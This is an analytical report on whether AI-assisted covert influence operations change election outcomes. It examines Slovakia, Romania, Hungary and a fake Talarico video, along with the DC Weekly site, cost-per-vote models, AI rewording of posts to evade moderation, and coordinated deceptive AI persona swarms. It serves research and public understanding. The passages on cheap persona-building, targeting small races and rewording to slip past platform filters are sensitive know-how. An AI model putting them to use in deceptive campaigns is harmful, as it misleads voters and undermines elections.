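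A researcher also has to decide whether a person's tenth view of a message adds as much as the first. Multiplying by views instead of people assumes that it does. Velez and colleagues found no clear increase in persuasion over eight weeks, but their test was weak because people in the covert group had on average only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. The voters Aggarwal and colleagues studied received hundreds of adverts, with almost no average effect on turnout, which is better evidence against adding up views.

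People can also pass a message on. If each voter an operation persuades wins over 0.2 others on average, and they do the same, the total rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25, and 850 votes become about 1,060. Nobody has a good estimate of that 0.2 for a covert operation. It would probably depend on who picked up the message, since a few people do most of the sharing. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a study of 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter, in which 0.3 per cent shared 80 per cent of the fake news during the 2020 campaign. About a fifth of the heaviest consumers of fake news followed at least one of these people.

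Finally, the effect of switched votes depends on where they are cast. Spread evenly over the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives, 850 switched votes would be about two per district and would almost never change a result. In a single district, they could overturn a lead of nearly 1,700. Researchers therefore need to calculate the effect separately for each race, using the number of people reached there, rather than rely on a national total. Operators who want to target a close race have to guess which races will be that close, because pre-election polls are rarely accurate enough to identify them.

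## Elections in which an operation was blamed for the result

After a surprising election result, politicians and journalists often blame an influence operation. Four recent cases involve AI: a fake recording in Slovakia in 2023, a TikTok campaign in Romania in 2024, a governing party's AI videos in Hungary in 2026, and a fake video about a US Senate candidate in Texas the same year. The side that the AI content favoured lost in Hungary and Texas, but this does not show that the content failed. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many votes changed in any of the four cases. The best-documented consequence is that a court annulled the first round of Romania's presidential election, which it could do without showing that the campaign had changed votes.

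### How to investigate a single election

A claim that a deepfake decided an election could mean that it changed who came first, who reached a run-off or which parties could form a government. Each outcome has its own margin, so investigators have to choose one before they can say how many votes the deepfake needed to change.

| Check | What investigators look for | What would count against the claim |
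| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Content that appeared before people voted and before opinion moved | The shift began earlier, or most people had already voted |
| Reach | Eligible voters who saw the content and had not yet voted | There were fewer of them than the votes needed |
| Polls | Surveys before and after, by the same firm with the same method | Support did not move, or moved the other way |
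| Rival explanations | Scandals, the economy, new candidates, errors common to all polls | The same shift appeared in races the operation never touched |
| Comparison groups | People or places with little exposure | They moved just as much |

Political scientists call this approach *process tracing*. They work out which intermediate events an explanation requires, then look for each of them. Most of the checks above are what Stephen Van Evera called hoop tests in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). Failing one seriously weakens a claim, but passing one does not confirm it. For example, a video can only have changed the vote if it was posted before the polls closed, but even if it was posted two days before, anything else that happened that week might also have changed the vote.

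If polls taken before and after an operation show no change, they can rule out a very large effect, but not one big enough to decide a close race. With 1,000 people in each poll, a shift has to reach about 4.4 points to stand out from sampling error.

### Slovakia: a fake recording two days before the vote

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Both said it was fake, and experts whom the news agency AFP consulted found signs of AI manipulation. Slovakia has a 48-hour campaign silence before elections, which limited how the party and the media could respond. Smer, a party led by Robert Fico that opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9 per cent of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's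 18.0.

Some foreign commentators described the Slovak election as the first swung by a deepfake. In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues write only that audio deepfakes "might have had an impact" on voters who moved to Smer. They give no figures, and nobody else seems to have any. The recording passes the timing check, but its reach is unknown because it spread across several platforms and nobody has counted how many eligible voters heard it.

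The gap between Slovakia's exit polls and its official count is evidence of polling error, not of a deepfake effect. Two exit polls on election night put Progressive Slovakia ahead, which made the count look like a late reversal. But exit polls survey people who have already voted, so any votes the recording changed would have shown up in those polls too.

Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. To create that lead from a tie, the recording would have had to switch 74,000 people to Smer in two days, or roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia. That would be a very large effect for one clip. Smer had also led most polls that year. In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), de Nadal and Jančárik argue that attention to the recording distracted from longer-standing causes, including distrust of institutions, sympathy for Russia,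 and Slovak politicians who spread false claims themselves.

The margin for forming a government was much smaller. The Slovak National Party, which joined Fico's coalition, cleared the 5 per cent threshold to enter parliament by about 0.6 points, or some 18,000 votes. If it had fallen short and its ten seats had gone to the other parties in proportion to their own, the coalition's other two parties would have held about 74 of 150 seats, just short of a majority. Nothing indicates that the recording won votes for the Slovak National Party, but Smer's comfortable lead alone does not rule out that the recording mattered.

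### Romania: an annulled first round

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist running as an independent, was in single digits in most polls before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He won the round with 22.9 per cent of the vote. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents about his TikTok campaign. They described about 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the final two weeks, and a TikTok user who had paid about $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending.

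Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result of the presidential election on 2 December 2024. On 6 December, after voting in the run-off had begun abroad, it annulled the whole election. Its reasons included the opaque use of digital technology and AI, and undeclared funding. The court was ruling on whether the campaign had been fair and transparent, so it did not have to decide how many votes activity on TikTok had changed.

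The documents are good evidence of coordination and undisclosed payment, but they contain much less about AI. Paying influencers through intermediaries is an old marketing technique, and a TikTok recommendation system that favours lively videos would promote them whether a person or a model had made them. The foreign role is also less clear than early coverage suggested. Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

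For the operation to have put Georgescu in the run-off, it would have to account for about 350,000 votes, his lead over the candidate in third place. Only 2,740 votes separated second from third, so a far smaller effect could have decided who faced him. His rise from single digits in the polls to first place could mean that a late campaign succeeded or that the polls had missed his supporters all along. Many Romanians were also angry with the governing parties, and the Constitutional Court had barred another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, in October, which left her supporters looking for someone else. Separating these explanations would require TikTok's records of which Romanians saw the promoted videos and some measure of how they had planned to vote before seeing them.

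The annulment was a second-order effect, a political change caused by the reaction to an operation. It may in turn have affected the repeat election of May 2025, in which Georgescu could not stand. The nationalist George Simion took 41 per cent in the first round, four points more than he and Georgescu had won between them in November. This suggests a smaller backlash than a comparison with Georgescu's 23 per cent alone would. Simion then lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the pro-EU mayor of Bucharest.

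### Hungary: AI in an open campaign

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost Hungary's April 2026 election. According to Krekó and colleagues, it had used AI-generated videos and images more heavily than any party in an EU country had before. Some depicted the horrors of war, and others showed Péter Magyar, leader of the opposition party Tisza, as a puppet of Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the European Commission's president. Most of the AI-generated content in the campaign was not an influence operation, because voters could see who was behind it.

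The AI material reached people partly through promotion that did not involve AI. Platforms had restricted political adverts, but advertisers still bought them and relaunched them after they were taken down. Some ran for hours each time. Pro-government media circulated a fake Tisza manifesto, written with AI, that promised extra taxes on pets. A printed paper carrying these "promises" then went to every household, despite a court ruling. A language model may have saved a few hours of writing, but the reach came from printing and delivery.

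The Political Capital Institute, a Hungarian research organisation, surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone in late March. Seventy-three per cent said they had come across AI-generated content on social media. Of those who had encountered deepfake videos, 52 per cent had been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 per cent reported having believed manipulated content at some point. The survey measured recalled exposure and confusion, although Krekó and colleagues describe it as measuring the content's impact. The 37 per cent figure may be too low, because people who still believe a manipulated video cannot report having been fooled by it. The published findings do not connect the survey responses to how people voted.

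Krekó and colleagues judge that the content was only partly successful and offer several reasons. Ninety per cent of respondents thought such tools entirely unacceptable in politics. Orbán faced a trusted challenger who answered false claims directly and talked about healthcare and corruption, and independent media had built up a large audience. People had also grown tired of government disinformation and had been warned what to expect. These reasons are plausible, but the survey can't show which mattered most or whether any of them changed votes. People can disapprove of a fake video and still come away more frightened of war. Without its AI videos, Fidesz might have lost by more, or by less if the videos repelled voters.

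### The fake video of James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a recently created X account posted two videos in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually abusing him as a pupil. The real former pupil told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video and that nothing of the kind had happened (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). A detection tool rated both videos more than 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated, but such tools make mistakes, and the pupil's denial is much better evidence.

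NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces how the claim spread. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos again, and other accounts pasted those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. Alethea, a threat intelligence company, counted about 857,000 views of one video within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

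Linvill and several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staging fake testimony and passing it to influencers. The three large accounts had spread the operation's stories before, and in 2024 it had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Linvill also said the operation often films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. The pattern is strong, but it is less direct evidence than an internal record or a payment tying someone to the videos would be.

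The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports the 857,000 views as "more than 850,000 people". But some of those views were repeats, and many must have come from outside Texas or from bots. This many views could correspond to anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand changed votes under the assumptions in the previous section's worked example.

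Identifiable American groups also used AI in misleading adverts during the race. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm that featured an AI-generated Talarico, and Tuquero's *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (2026) reports on several more from a conservative non-profit. A survey that asked Texans whether they had seen "a deepfake of Talarico" would count these adverts together with the covert Russian video.

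### What the chatbots added

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited sources that did not mention the accusation. The likely cause is a *data void*, a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. For the first day, most of the writing about the accusation came from people spreading it.

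The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative and took it to a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first point is reasonable, but NewsGuard's test cannot support the second, because it shows what the chatbots would tell someone who asked, not how many people asked. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 per cent of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. A voter who asks whether Talarico faces such an accusation has usually heard the rumour already, so a wrong answer confirms it for them.

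AI Overviews may matter more than chatbots here, because they appear to people who only meant to run a search. They also did worse than chatbots in a broader test by NPR and NewsGuard. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The Talarico answers may therefore reflect the lack of fact-checks on the first day rather than typical behaviour. An operation that releases a new claim every few days could still repeatedly exploit the time before fact-checks appear.

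### Why the Texas result does not settle the matter

Talarico beat his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. Birenbaum reported Paxton's concession for the Texas Tribune. The result does not show whether the video worked, because a small effect barely changes either candidate's chance of winning. A Talarico loss would not have shown this either, though many people would have credited the video for it.

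Bayes' rule, which tells people how far new evidence should change their minds, makes this precise:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the video had the effect ÷ chance of the result if it had none)

Suppose Talarico had a 70 per cent chance of winning if the video had no effect, and a 68 per cent chance if it cut his margin by a quarter of a point. His victory multiplies the odds that the video cut his margin by that much, rather than had no effect, by 0.68 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.97. A defeat would have multiplied them by 0.32 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.07. Someone who initially gave the two possibilities equal chances would put the probability of the quarter-point effect at about 49 per cent after a win or 52 per cent after a loss.

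Other factors could explain the result. *James Talarico leads Ken Paxton in early Texas Senate returns* (Birenbaum and Guo, 2026) notes that Talarico had led the polling average for months. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) points to record spending, Paxton's legal and ethical controversies, and a Republican Party split over his nomination. Democrats also beat their polls across the country, according to *After the Vote*, a review by the social media monitoring company Open Measures. So if Talarico did better than his final polls, that would not show that the video had won him sympathy, because candidates who had not been faked also did better than theirs.

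Days before the video, a viral recording claimed that Talarico had checked into a health care facility, when he was at home with flu. *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't* (Saul, 2026) discusses several theories about who was behind the recording. Because these events were so close together, any shift in a late October poll could have come from the recording, the video, the news coverage of either, or the television adverts.

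The Talarico video may also have been meant to change who voted rather than persuade voters. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, told NPR that posts in the last weeks of a campaign are more about making people angry or afraid enough to affect turnout. To test for this effect, researchers would need to know which registered Texans saw the video while they could still vote, and then check turnout records. No such study appears to exist.

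### What intelligence agencies mean by success

*No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, September 2026) reported on a classified US assessment of the 2024 presidential election. Several anonymous sources said the assessment had found no evidence that a foreign adversary successfully interfered. It also found that Russia, Iran and China had run influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant and favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris, while China targeted particular races.

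The headline may refer only to attacks on voting systems, and not to whether the campaigns persuaded anyone. The article does not define "successfully", but the agencies' earlier public reports use "interference" only for such attacks. Matishak describes the new findings as consistent with the reports on 2020 and 2022, in which foreign governments had avoided hacking election systems and chosen influence campaigns instead. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made the same distinction in 2026 when he told NPR that there was no sign of interference but "a pretty robust influence environment".

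If the 2024 assessment follows this practice, it is valuable evidence that no foreign actor altered the vote count, but almost no evidence about persuasion, because US agencies do not analyse American public opinion. Agencies that did not look for changes in opinion would find no evidence of them whether or not there were any. Intercepted messages may show what the Russian government wanted and what its contractors claimed to have achieved, but they can't show why someone in Pennsylvania didn't vote.

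### Changing the subject

Linvill thinks votes are often the wrong thing to measure. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR. With Patrick Warren and other colleagues at Clemson, he has measured how much Storm-1516 changes what people talk about, an effect that is much easier to detect. He and Warren discuss the results in the podcast interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

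The researchers followed 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed luxury purchases, which Storm-1516 spread over about a year and a half. Each story contained a word that almost nobody had used about him before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers measured what share of the posts on X mentioning Zelenskyy also contained the story's word, in the weeks before and after the story's release. The share started near zero and averaged about 8 per cent in the week after release.

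This is an unusually clean before-and-after comparison, because hardly anyone would have linked Zelenskyy to Cartier in those weeks without the operation. Still, the 8 per cent includes anyone who used the word, so fact-checkers, people mocking the story and the operation's own accounts could all be in it. The 11 cases were also well documented, and unnoticed stories rarely are, which would push the average up. A share of posts also doesn't show whether the stories replaced discussion of other subjects or just added more posts.

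The claim that changing online conversation affects politics is reasonable but unproven. Linvill suggests that legislators may mistake what they see online for their constituents' views. An operation could then shift policy without changing any voter's mind, and researchers would have to look for the effect in legislators' speeches and votes.

### Distrust and the liar's dividend

Publicity about fakes can also change how people treat genuine information. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' fears that voters will start to doubt what is real, and experiments give those fears some support. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in the UK a fake video of Barack Obama. More than a third of those who saw a short, deceptive cut were unsure whether to believe it, compared with just over a quarter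 of those who saw the full version, which reveals the trick. Far more people were unsure than were fooled, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

Politicians can exploit this doubt to gain a *liar's dividend*, the support they keep by falsely calling a true story fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals and then read a response from the politician. In some responses the politician stressed that nobody could know what was true any more, and in others the politician called the story an attack by opponents. Both raised support for the politician, including among members of other parties, and worked better than an apology or silence.

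In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, politicians' denials of a real scandal worked when participants had read about it but mostly failed when they had watched a video of it. The experiments predate today's video generators, and a politician who disowns a genuine recording now has a more believable excuse. The experiments also found no fall in general trust in the media, but each participant saw only one denial, so they did not measure the effect of years of such denials.

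Distrust of elections is harder to attribute to an operation. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) found in survey experiments that Americans were more likely to lose faith in democracy when they read that a foreign power had backed the other party than when it had backed their own. So merely revealing an operation can divide people. But domestic politicians probably have more influence over whether voters accept a result. During the 2026 midterms, Open Measures saw thousands of accounts spread rumours of fraud on election day. The rumours faded sharply after Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts that cast doubt on voting machines, but those failed to catch on widely. Other things changed in the same days, including the vote counts, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, the influence of domestic politicians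 is a strong rival explanation for distrust that is blamed on foreign trolls.

### Whether publicity does the operators' work

Some researchers argue that exposing a weak operation helps it. Its posts may have reached a few hundred people, while a news story about it reaches hundreds of thousands. Contractors such as the Social Design Agency can benefit from that exposure, and Eady and colleagues suggested that the Internet Research Agency's greatest success may have been to convince Americans that its campaign had worked.

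The best experimental support comes from *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow. In two online experiments, participants warned about deepfakes became no better at spotting them, but were more likely to think that the videos they watched, including real ones, were fake. General warnings can increase the doubt that makes a liar's dividend possible.

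The Talarico video is a good argument against staying silent. It had hundreds of thousands of views before most journalists wrote about it, so it didn't need their coverage to find an audience. AI tools repeated the accusation while there was little reliable material to contradict it, and the former pupil's denial gave search engines and chatbots more reliable material to use. Unlike the warnings in the experiments, a specific correction like that identifies the fake video instead of encouraging people to doubt all videos.

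The case for not publicizing an operation is much stronger when it has no audience. Investigators can report its accounts to platforms and AI companies without a press campaign, and can use the Breakout Scale to decide which operations are urgent. If they do publish, they can say in the headline that the audience was small, and avoid counting views as people or treating activity as evidence of influence.

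In 2024, US agencies issued public statements about foreign threats to the election, sometimes more than once a week. Matishak reported that in 2026, officials told Congress they would write two more classified reports before the midterms but release no further declassified information or warnings to the public. This secrecy denied operators some publicity, but it also left voters dependent on private companies, universities and journalists to learn who was behind a video like the one of Talarico.

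## How much of an operation's effect can be credited to AI

If an AI-assisted operation changes an election, the AI may not have made the difference, because the sponsors might have done just as well with human writers. There is good evidence that AI helps propagandists publish more, but very little on whether it wins them more votes. Cheaper writing alone probably wins few extra votes, since getting people to read content is usually harder than producing it. AI could add much more if it also runs the operation's personas and holds their conversations.

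### Dividing the total

Let V₀ be the number of votes a candidate would get with no operation, V₁ the number with the operation its sponsors would have run without AI, and V₂ the number with the AI-assisted operation. The total effect is

V₂ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁)

Let V₀ be the candidate's votes with no operation, V₁ the votes with the operation run without AI, and V₂ the votes with the operation run with AI. V₁ − V₀ is the operation's effect without AI, and V₂ − V₁ is the effect AI adds. In the invented examples below, the candidate needs 1,000 extra votes to win.

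| Invented operation | Extra votes without AI | Extra votes with AI | AI's added effect | Does the candidate win? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid influencers read out scripts, which AI now drafts | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | Yes, with or without AI |
| Fake news sites with few readers publish far more | 20 | 60 | 40 | No |
| Fake neighbours chat to people in local groups | 700 | 1,200 | 500 | Only with AI |
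| A clumsy deepfake gives the campaign away | 1,100 | 600 | −500 | Only without AI |

The influencers succeed with no contribution from AI. AI triples the effect of the fake news sites, but the operation still fails.

The political outcome without AI is hard to estimate because it depends on what the operation's sponsors would have done instead. They might have hired writers and had less money left for promotion, or copied other people's articles. If they would not have run the operation at all, its whole effect is due to AI.

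Saying that AI caused a certain percentage of an effect can also mislead. Suppose an operation wins 100 votes with neither AI nor paid promotion, 200 with AI alone, 300 with promotion alone and 600 with both. Removing the AI would lose half of the 600 votes, and removing the promotion would lose two-thirds. Both figures are correct, but they add up to more than 100 per cent because AI and promotion make each other more effective.

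### DC Weekly before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website run by a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Its operators switched to AI partway through the operation, so *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could compare the site before and after the switch.

Most of the articles were filler that made the site look like a real newspaper. The operators mixed in more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

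Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied their filler almost word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. After that, new articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories elsewhere but used different words, and one carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Some included stray notes about the operators' instructions, such as a request for "a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians". Other notes showed that the operators also used AI to score news stories for importance, probably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

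Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles that one site posted between April and November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period.

They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used software to sort the articles' vocabulary into 28 topics, then calculated each article's *entropy*, which is zero for an article about only one topic and rises as the article spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures how mixed a typical article was, not how many subjects the site covered. A site with 28 articles, each about a different topic, would score zero. The change in the site's sources is better evidence of wider coverage, because mainstream outlets report on more subjects than partisan ones do.

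To test persuasiveness, the researchers ran a preregistered survey experiment with 892 American adults and analysed responses from 880. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Participants read articles from only one period, rated their agreement with each article's main point from 1 to 5, and rated the website's credibility.

Both the copied articles and the AI rewrites substantially raised agreement with their main points. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513). These figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval that extends no further than about 0.05 in either direction, so AI probably had little effect on the site's credibility. Using AI, the operators could publish more without making each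 article noticeably less convincing.

### What else changed at DC Weekly

The operators chose when to adopt AI, and they changed other things around the same time. After the switch, they took most of their stories from Fox News and a range of Russian state media. The extra material could have raised output by itself. But AI may have made it possible to use these sources, since it could translate Russian articles and give mainstream ones the slant the operators wanted. In that case, any increase in output from the new sources is part of AI's effect.

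The site's output had also fallen sharply in the two months before the switch. If a site publishes 50 articles a day in spring, 20 in August and 120 in October, its October output is 2.4 times the spring level but 6 times the August level. Wack and colleagues sensibly used the busier months as their main baseline, but this doesn't explain the dip. The operators might have slowed down while they set up the new system, or run short of money and then received more. Extra funding could also have paid for the higher output.

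News events make the changes in topics harder to interpret. Between June and October 2023, the software's average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch. The increases remained when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, but they could not tell whether the operators had intended the increases.

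The survey compared AI rewrites with articles that the operators had copied from other outlets, so it doesn't show whether AI writes better or worse than propagandists do. Copying was already very cheap, so AI's main benefit may have been a larger supply of suitable stories, with less obvious plagiarism, rather than lower labour costs.

Wack and colleagues measured neither the site's audience nor anyone's vote, which is the biggest gap in their study. A reader who followed a link to the yacht story might have found the site just as convincing with less than half the filler. If so, AI added almost nothing to the site's effect on opinion. AI may have helped more after the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. Within months, several sites using the same methods appeared, posing as newspapers from other American cities.

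### Why cheaper content saves so little

Suppose production is 20 per cent of an operation's total cost, and the other 80 per cent goes on getting the content in front of people. If AI makes production 90 per cent cheaper and all else stays equal, the cost of each persuaded voter falls to

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

of what it was, a saving of 18 per cent. With the same budget, the sponsors could persuade about 22 per cent more voters (1 ÷ 0.82), assuming that additional voters are no harder to reach. Even free content would save only 20 per cent.

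The 90 per cent cut is, if anything, an underestimate. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of writing ten news articles a day. Human writers would cost about $4,500 a month at a Chinese content service's prices, compared with 30 cents for Google's Gemini model and $9 for Meta's Llama 3 on a rented computer. But these figures cover only the writing, not finding readers or checking for the sort of stray notes that gave DC Weekly away.

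The saving from AI depends heavily on how much of an operation's cost goes on production. If production is 5 per cent of the cost, the saving would be less than 5 per cent of the total; if it is 80 per cent, the saving would be 72 per cent. An article costs the same to write however many people read it, so production tends to be a smaller share of the cost in a mass campaign than in a small one. Production was probably a large share of the IRA's costs, since adverts took up only a tiny part of its budget.

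Cheaper writing alone would not have brought the IRA a better audience. It already produced millions of tweets, most of which went to a small group of people who leaned towards Trump. Other operations have also reached large audiences without modern AI. CSMaP's *Foreign Influence Campaigns*, a research summary from New York University, reports that the deceptive networks in Appel and colleagues' study reached at least 37 million Facebook users during the 2020 US elections, two years before ChatGPT was released. If an operation is limited by how much attention it can get, publishing ten times as many posts may mostly make them compete with each other for the same readers.

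### When AI changes more than the writing

The 18 per cent figure assumes that AI affects only the cost of production. If AI also doubled the share of people an operation persuaded, perhaps because personas could answer their objections, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to 0.82 ÷ 2, or 41 per cent of the original. Better targeting could have a similar effect by showing the same adverts to people who are more open to persuasion. A credible persona might also reduce the cost of distribution if real members of a group share its posts.

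AI could also make small elections worth attacking. Suppose a sponsor would pay up to $15,000 to influence a mayoral race. Learning about the town, building local personas and writing their posts would cost $40,000 with human staff or $4,000 with AI, and promotion would cost another $6,000. The sponsor would not run the operation for $46,000 but would run it with AI for $10,000. If it moved 300 votes, which could be enough to decide a mayoral race, all 300 would be AI's added effect because the operation would not have happened without it.

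Williams and colleagues tested how well AI handles local detail by having models write false claims about members of the UK Parliament and about when and where to vote in particular areas. Across their experiments, 2,340 participants judged whether a human or an AI had written each item. For the claims about politicians, participants judged text from Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to be human-written more often than text that humans had written. This was not true of either model's false voting information. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

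A local operation needs more than convincing text. Members of a town's Facebook group may know one another, so a stranger with strong views on a proposed bypass might attract more suspicion there than in a national debate. No published study appears to have compared how many small races operators targeted before and after generative AI became available.

### The price of a vote

Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of getting people's attention when they compared chatbots with conventional campaign adverts. They used three methods to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, then divided the cost of each conversation by the lasting effect they had found in their survey experiment, about 5 percentage points.

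| Method | Cost | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote | Estimated scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip | $50 per 1,000 views | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 votes from 42 million viewers in a month |
| Meta adverts inviting people to chat | $3.68 per conversation | 5 points | $74 | No estimate |
| Meta adverts offering $1 to chat | $2.64 per conversation | 5 points | $53 | 57,000 votes if half of American adults saw the offer |
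| Prolific, a website for paid surveys | $2.39 per conversation | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 votes from all 110,000 active US users |

With unpaid invitations, AI now accounts for little of the cost. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on adverts to get 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, while running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. Recruitment made up 99 per cent of the cost. If the model had been free, the cost per vote would have fallen by only a dollar.

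Chen and colleagues' assumptions favour the chatbots. They discounted only the adverts' persuasive effect, and they used the price campaign practitioners gave them, $50 per 1,000 views, although Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, an advert would cost between $5 and $16 per vote even if it kept only 1 per cent of its effect.

The chatbots' advantage also disappears if their effect shrinks much outside the survey. The cheapest chatbot method costs $48 per vote, so it would cost more than adverts, at $100 per vote, if it lost more than about 52 per cent of its effect. If the chatbots kept only 14 per cent of their effect, the median estimate that Chen and colleagues' experts gave for adverts, they would cost between about $340 and $530 per vote. That percentage is probably too low for chatbots, because people who accept an invitation to chat are already attentive. Still,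 the study provides stronger evidence that recruiting people is expensive than that chatbots are cheaper than adverts.

It also compares two kinds of campaigning, rather than one operation with and without AI. To measure AI's added effect, researchers would need to compare the chatbot with a paid human in the same chat window. Newer models have outperformed human persuaders in such experiments, but the sponsor would still have to pay to find people willing to talk.

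In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot was not noticeably more persuasive when it pretended to be human, as covert personas do. The chatbot told some of the 5,198 participants that it was human and others that it was AI. The difference in its effect was 0.00 on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.018 five weeks later, with a standard error below 0.04 each time. A false identity might still help an operator start a conversation, which the experiment could not test because participants had already agreed to take part.

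### Rewording the same message

Influence operations often post one message from many accounts. People may notice the repetition and distrust the message, and platforms can easily find identical posts. AI can reword the message for each account. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this rewording makes the message more persuasive.

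Researchers used ChatGPT to reword repeated posts from two real campaigns. One campaign claimed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 US election, and the other promoted the COVID-19 conspiracy video "Plandemic". The reworded posts used 44 per cent more varied vocabulary but kept nearly the same meaning. The researchers then showed 1,200 people identical posts, reworded posts or unrelated ones.

Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the false claims. Compared with the control group, people who saw the reworded posts thought that more people agreed with the campaign's broad narrative, while the increase for identical posts was not significant. The difference between the two kinds of post is the best estimate of AI's added effect here, because the campaign was otherwise the same. That difference was far from significant (P = 0.487), so these results do not show that AI added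 to the effect.

People were less willing to share the identical posts than the control posts, but this was not true of the reworded posts. Again, the difference between identical and reworded posts was not statistically significant. After people saw the reworded posts, belief in the exact claims rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the analysis was unplanned and the result was barely significant.

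Dash and colleagues may have missed AI's main advantage, because everyone in the experiment saw their assigned posts. On a real platform, a filter might remove the identical posts and leave the reworded ones. The AI-text detectors the researchers tried failed to identify the rewordings. If AI helped ten times as many of an operation's posts survive moderation, it could increase the operation's effect without making any single post more persuasive.

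### Coordinated AI personas

The strongest claims for AI's added effect concern groups of personas that work together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a *swarm* as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities over time, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. They warn that a swarm could create a false consensus. People may give an opinion more weight when a dozen apparently unrelated neighbours share it than when one stranger argues for it.

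Schroeder and colleagues make only conditional claims about these harms, and the evidence from 2026 covers only parts of the process. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 127 people discussed topics in a group chat with three AI agents. Opinions changed most when all three agents disagreed with the participant. Human majorities also sway people, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

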